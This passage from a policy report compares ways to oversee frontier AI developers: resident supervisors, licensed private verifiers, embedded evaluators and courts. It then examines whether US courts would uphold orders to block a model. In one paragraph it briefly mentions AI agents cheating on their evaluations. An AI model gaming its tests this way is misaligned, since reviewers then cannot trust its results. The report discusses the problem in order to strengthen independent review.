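Resident teams at five AI developers would cost more than CAISSI's whole budget, but they would be a small expense for the industry. At IFP's price per person, teams of 10 to 12 would cost a total of $17.5 million to $21 million a year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people on each of the eight largest American banking groups. Teams of that size would cost $26 million to $35 million, or at most $7 million per developer. Congress could fund the teams through a fee on the developers, which is how many financial regulators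 are funded, so that they wouldn't depend on yearly appropriations.

Wills accepts that supervisors with this much discretion could act arbitrarily, or become too deferential to companies that can offer them much higher salaries. Their access to company secrets would also make them targets for hackers. Banking and nuclear supervision offer some protections. A law could require supervisors to move to a different company at least every five years, and to wait several years before working for a company they had supervised. Another team could examine the same question at every developer at once, which would show whether one supervisor had become unusually lenient. Supervisors could reduce the security risk by testing models on the developer's premises and never taking a copy of the weights.

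Secrecy would be harder to deal with. Companies speak more freely to supervisors who keep what they say confidential, and in the Unicorn story the whole dispute stays private. But outsiders then can't tell good supervision from regulatory capture. A yearly report to a legislative committee, listing every serious finding and when it was made and remedied, would at least expose the kind of delay that preceded the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

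### Private verifiers and the client who pays

The July text of the FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the bill, argues in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up. Private verifiers could also pay salaries that governments can't.

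The market for verifiers hardly exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be quicker to set up and more independent. A verifier with so few potential clients would also be open to pressure from each one. If it had two clients of equal size, for example, losing either would halve its income.

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had others recheck part of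 their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The same changes would suit AI. Developers could pay into a pool, the government could choose each developer's verifier, and a second verifier could repeat a sample of the tests. A fee that doesn't depend on the result, as in the Illinois law, is a weaker protection because the developer can still hire someone else next year. Rechecking would catch invented results more easily than lenient judgement, however. A second auditor can remeasure smoke from a chimney and get a clear answer, but two honest verifiers might disagree about whether a 90% safeguard is good enough.

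A verifier also has to report its findings to someone who can act on them, but the July text of FRONTIER requires a referral to the Secretary only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A better rule would require the verifier to send every serious finding to the developer and the government on the same day. The government could then decide whether to intervene before the release, and the developer couldn't hide the finding by changing verifiers.

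### The evaluators already inside

Two developers have given outsiders internal access without a law requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

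OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This is a real improvement on a company's own account of its tests. METR's staff can now compare from the inside how two competing developers work, which hardly anyone else can do. But the comparison with bank examiners leaves out that examiners work for an agency that can give orders. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators a veto over a release or any other risk decision. If METR's staff thought the release in the 90% case was indefensible, they could tell the company and publish a report, perhaps after the model was on sale.

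In a parliamentary hearing recorded in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the British MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted "a lot of the evidence" in an evaluator's publication about its use of AI to keep AI safe. He gave no details, and a company may have good security reasons for the redactions, but an outside reader can't check. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that developers file the full versions of their own safety reports confidentially with a regulator, and that someone other than the company settle disputes about redactions. The same approach would work for evaluators' publications.

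Burnham included independent checks among the four principles he put to MPs at that hearing, and said the experts might work inside the laboratories. If a law gave them that access, a developer couldn't end the arrangement after a bad report.

### Courts after the harm

A court has strengths that the other reviewers lack. Lawyers can demand internal emails, question executives under oath and cross-examine the developer's experts, and a judge can appoint a neutral expert. The judge doesn't work for the developer or the president. A court can also deal with a danger that no regulator had thought of, and it can compensate the victims.

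But victims have to show that the developer's carelessness caused their injury. Suppose an attacker gets past the safeguards in the 90% case within ten attempts. On the simplified figures used earlier, an attacker has about a 65% chance of doing so when the safeguards hold 90% of the time, and about a 10% chance when they hold 99% of the time. The stricter safeguards would therefore have stopped about 85% of the attackers who succeeded:

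1 − (10 / 65) ≈ 85%

That is good evidence that lowering the requirement made the difference. The developer would reply that the attacker would have used the rival's model instead. If the rival's safeguards also failed one time in ten, the victims could lose their case even though the release was careless. They would also have to prove which model the attacker used, which may be impossible if the attacker ran downloaded weights on a private computer.

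Courts are also slow. In September 2014, a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, more than four years after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig.

The developer may also run out of money. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy less than three months after its power lines started a 2018 fire that killed 85 people. A catastrophe caused by AI could cost far more.

In its June blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI accepted liability for severe harm without a blanket exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this liability would make the blueprint's other duties effective, but points out that OpenAI stated it only as a principle and left Congress to write a workable standard.

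| | Access | Expertise | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and British testers | By agreement | Good, but scarce in the US | Before release, if the developer cooperates | Under ministers or the White House |
| Bank-style supervisors | Documents, meetings and staff, by law | Grows with time at one company | Before release, and during internal use | At risk of capture |
| Private verifiers | Set by statute | Can pay market salaries | Depends on the reporting schedule | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them |
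| Embedded evaluators | Deep, by contract | Specialists | Before release, but with no power to delay it | Can publish, subject to redactions |
| Courts | Compulsory, once someone sues | Hired or appointed experts | Usually after the harm | Strong |

### How much does the reviewer have to know?

A test of clear unreasonableness makes the reviewer's job easier. A reviewer that substitutes its own judgement has to estimate the risk at least as well as the developer, but a deferential reviewer can start with the developer's reasoning, much as bank supervisors ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision. In the 90% case, it would look in the file for evidence about the rival's safeguards. If the developer never collected any, the reviewer doesn't need expertise in machine learning to see that the main argument for the release has no support. It could spot an unanswered warning from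 the safety team just as easily.

A well-written file takes much more skill to judge, because the reviewer has to know whether a test measured what the developer says it measured. CAISI has written about AI agents that cheat on their evaluations. IFP adds that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it found a real solution, or failed only because the question was faulty. An official who read only the summary would miss these problems, and developers would soon learn to write summaries that satisfy such officials.

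The reviewer therefore needs at least a small team that can repeat the developer's most important tests. The team would need to repeat only a few of them. If it chose these at random after the developer had submitted its results, the developer would have to run every one carefully. The team would also need to know what other developers test for, because it couldn't tell from the developer's file alone which tests were missing.

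Even this team might be less accurate than the deferential reviewer in the earlier invented example. No public body has yet shown that level of accuracy with frontier models.

Nobody has the expertise to judge some dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). More staff wouldn't enable a reviewer to settle whether those methods will work. The legislature would have to decide beforehand whether a developer may proceed when nobody knows if its safeguards will work.

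## Would US courts uphold an order against a developer?

A federal court would probably uphold an order to hold back a dangerous model if Congress had clearly authorised the order and officials had given the developer a fair chance to respond. No court has yet decided such a case, so predictions rely on rulings about power stations, encryption software, film censorship and rotten poultry, and on two lawsuits that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon in 2026.

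### An agency needs a statute

A judge would first ask where the official's power came from. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and under the major questions doctrine they need "clear congressional authorization" to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency argued that its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants let it push the industry from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly authorized this.

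That much is settled law, and Mark and Scher (2025) predict in *Governing AI R&D* that the doctrine would also apply to compulsory approval of AI models. They find no existing agency with the necessary power. NIST can write technical standards but can't enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, lets a president prioritise defence orders and collect information from industry. Its purpose is to secure supplies, so it is a poor basis for stopping a release. Just Security noted that President Trump's June order on AI cited no statute.

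The leading bills in Congress would largely solve this problem, because each expressly lets officials block a model. The doctrine could still limit how officials use the vaguer clauses, such as the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A developer would argue that Congress doesn't set a national safety standard indirectly, through a rule about documents.

Writing general rules would also take time. Mark and Scher write that White House review of a major draft rule can take 90 days, public comment another 60, and review of the final version 90 more, for a total of 240 days, not counting drafting. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process. An order about one model could avoid it, but developers would have less warning of what officials expected.

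### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Export Control Reform Act covers sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country. When someone in Toronto uses a model such as Fable, the weights stay on the developer's servers and only the answers cross the border. To apply the Act, the Commerce Department would have to argue that using the model amounts to receiving controlled technology.

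Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. They may still give weight to a reading that is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. The department's reading would be weak on consistency, because the department previously advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

The government could reply that the major questions doctrine has less force in foreign affairs. The Supreme Court has not settled this. In February 2026 it held that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

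A developer could lose even if it has the better reading of the law. The export statute exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a company generally has to show that officials plainly exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that they misread the statute.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court.

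Anthropic won the first case in August. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the statute covered covert sabotage by an "adversary", not a supplier arguing openly about contract terms. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials prepared one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. They warned in it that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic had no access to the copies the military was running, and the government stopped defending the claim. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them.

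On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The majority read "manipulate" as simply controlling something skilfully, so Anthropic's motives did not matter, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile people. The majority also held that national security judgements deserve more deference, and it rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims.

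Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

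Both cases concern government purchasing, where officials have wide discretion. A ban on selling a model to anyone would be more restrictive, and judges might examine it more closely. But the appeals court's ruling depended heavily on one verb, so if Congress lets officials block an "unacceptable" danger without defining that term, one court might require strong evidence while another accepts the Secretary's word.

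### Are model weights speech?

A developer's second defence would be the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the amendment covers software or the output of a language model. Lower courts usually separate what code expresses from what it does.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function.

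Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech, without giving the model any rights of its own.

Their view of weights is plausible but far from certain. A language model's function is to produce language, so function and expression are harder to separate than in a DVD program. A developer could also point to a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. Choosing how a model answers might count as expression too.

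If releasing a model is speech, an order blocking it is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that a direct ban on publishing information is unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A forecast that someone might use a model to build a weapon would rarely meet that standard.

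Licensing schemes get more lenient treatment if they have certain safeguards, which the Supreme Court developed largely in a 1965 case about film censorship. Mark and Scher list four:

- clear standards for approval
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The last of these would be a problem for the MONITOR Act, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the film-censorship rules apply, officials who are still unsure about a model would have to approve it.

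A licensing rule doesn't need these procedural safeguards if it applies regardless of what anyone says. An order to restore the technical safeguards in the 90% case to 99% might qualify, because it concerns how well they work. But if they exist to block questions about pathogens, a court might decide that the order depends on subject matter. The government would then have to show a compelling interest and a narrow remedy.

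US courts could uphold an order backed by good evidence. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. In 2025 it unanimously upheld a law that would shut down TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, and gave weight to Congress's predictions about national security.

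### Why disclosure laws are open to challenge too

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make a company speak. A state may generally require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service it sells, but has more difficulty requiring it to disclose its opinions.

California lost two such cases in 2024 in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. One law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. The other required online businesses to assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court found that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

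A developer could use these rulings to challenge SB 53, which requires it to explain its approach to catastrophic risk and summarise its assessments. California has a better argument than it had against the social media companies, because test results and whether a model helps to make a pathogen are matters of fact rather than political opinion. The duty to report a theft of model weights is probably even easier to defend. The hardest part to defend is the requirement that a developer give its own judgement of how dangerous its model is.

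An order to repair a filter might not require the developer to say anything. Some disclosure requirements may therefore be harder to defend in court than a narrow power to order safeguard repairs, even if legislators choose disclosure because it seems milder.

### Can officials act before a hearing?

The Constitution's due process guarantee normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something a company is entitled to. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra procedure and the government's reasons for avoiding it.

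In the Anthropic case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon should have given notice first. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude, and officials had shown no urgency. Judge Lin relied partly on an August 2026 ruling about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Under that ruling, the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and let such a company reply, at least in writing, unless the government can show a need for urgency.

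In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize poultry that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue later. Mark and Scher think a court would apply the same reasoning to a model that posed an imminent danger.

The later hearing must still come reasonably soon. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a suspended bank officer might wait 90 days after requesting a hearing to get a decision. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary 30 days from the request, so its timing looks safe. The bank officer lost his case even though he was out of his job while he waited, which weakens the objection a developer could make that a month is a large part of a frontier model's commercial life.

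Who bears the burden depends partly on whether the developer already has permission. A company that holds a licence has an entitlement to protect, while an applicant may not. Mark and Scher therefore advise Congress to state when the entitlement begins and to let licences expire unless the company renews them. They leave open whether a developer could also demand compensation for the money it invested in a blocked model.

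### Does "unreasonable" give fair warning?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it however they like. Courts are stricter about this when a law carries criminal penalties or restricts speech. The Supreme Court has reached different results on similar wording:

| Wording | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable restraint of trade | Criminal antitrust law | Upheld, 1913 |
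| "Unjust or unreasonable" charges | Prices of necessities | Struck down, 1921 |
| "Unreasonably low prices" meant to destroy competition | Sales below cost | Upheld, 1963 |
| "Serious potential risk" of injury | Longer sentences for repeat offenders | Struck down, 2015 |

The 2015 case threatens an AI law less than it appears to. The law in that case required judges to imagine how people typically commit a crime and then estimate the risk of that imagined version. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A reviewer who judged one release on the developer's own records would be applying the standard to actual conduct.

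Congress can reduce the remaining doubt by punishing only disobedience to a specific order. Once an official has told a developer what to fix, the developer can't easily complain that the law is vague. New York's original ban was more open to that complaint, because a developer could have broken it before any official had told it that the risk was unreasonable. Even under that ban, the developer in the 90% case would struggle to claim surprise, since its own framework had required 99% until shortly before the release.

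### Could Congress make the regulator independent?

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason, overruling a 1935 decision that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions in the same way. In a separate case the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition".

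A new AI commission would have no such tradition. If it could give orders to developers, the president could probably dismiss members who blocked a friend's model or refused to block a critic's. The ruling removes one protection against political favouritism that Congress might have added. It doesn't weaken the orders themselves, and it changes little for bills that give the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president could already dismiss.

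Congress can still set procedural rules, and the Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require support from both parties. The rule would also slow emergency orders, so Congress might apply it only to orders lasting longer than a few weeks.

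Another option is to separate the testers from the officials who give orders. The Court counted writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power. A board that only tested models and published its findings would do none of these, so Congress might still be able to protect its members. The Court did not say where the limit is, however. The president could overrule such a board but could not keep its findings secret.

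Anthropic proposes letting a judge decide whether to block a model. This would give the decision-maker the firmest protection from dismissal, because federal judges have life tenure. But a judge can rule only on cases that someone brings. If only the Commerce Department could bring them, a president could still protect a favoured developer by telling the department not to bring a case.
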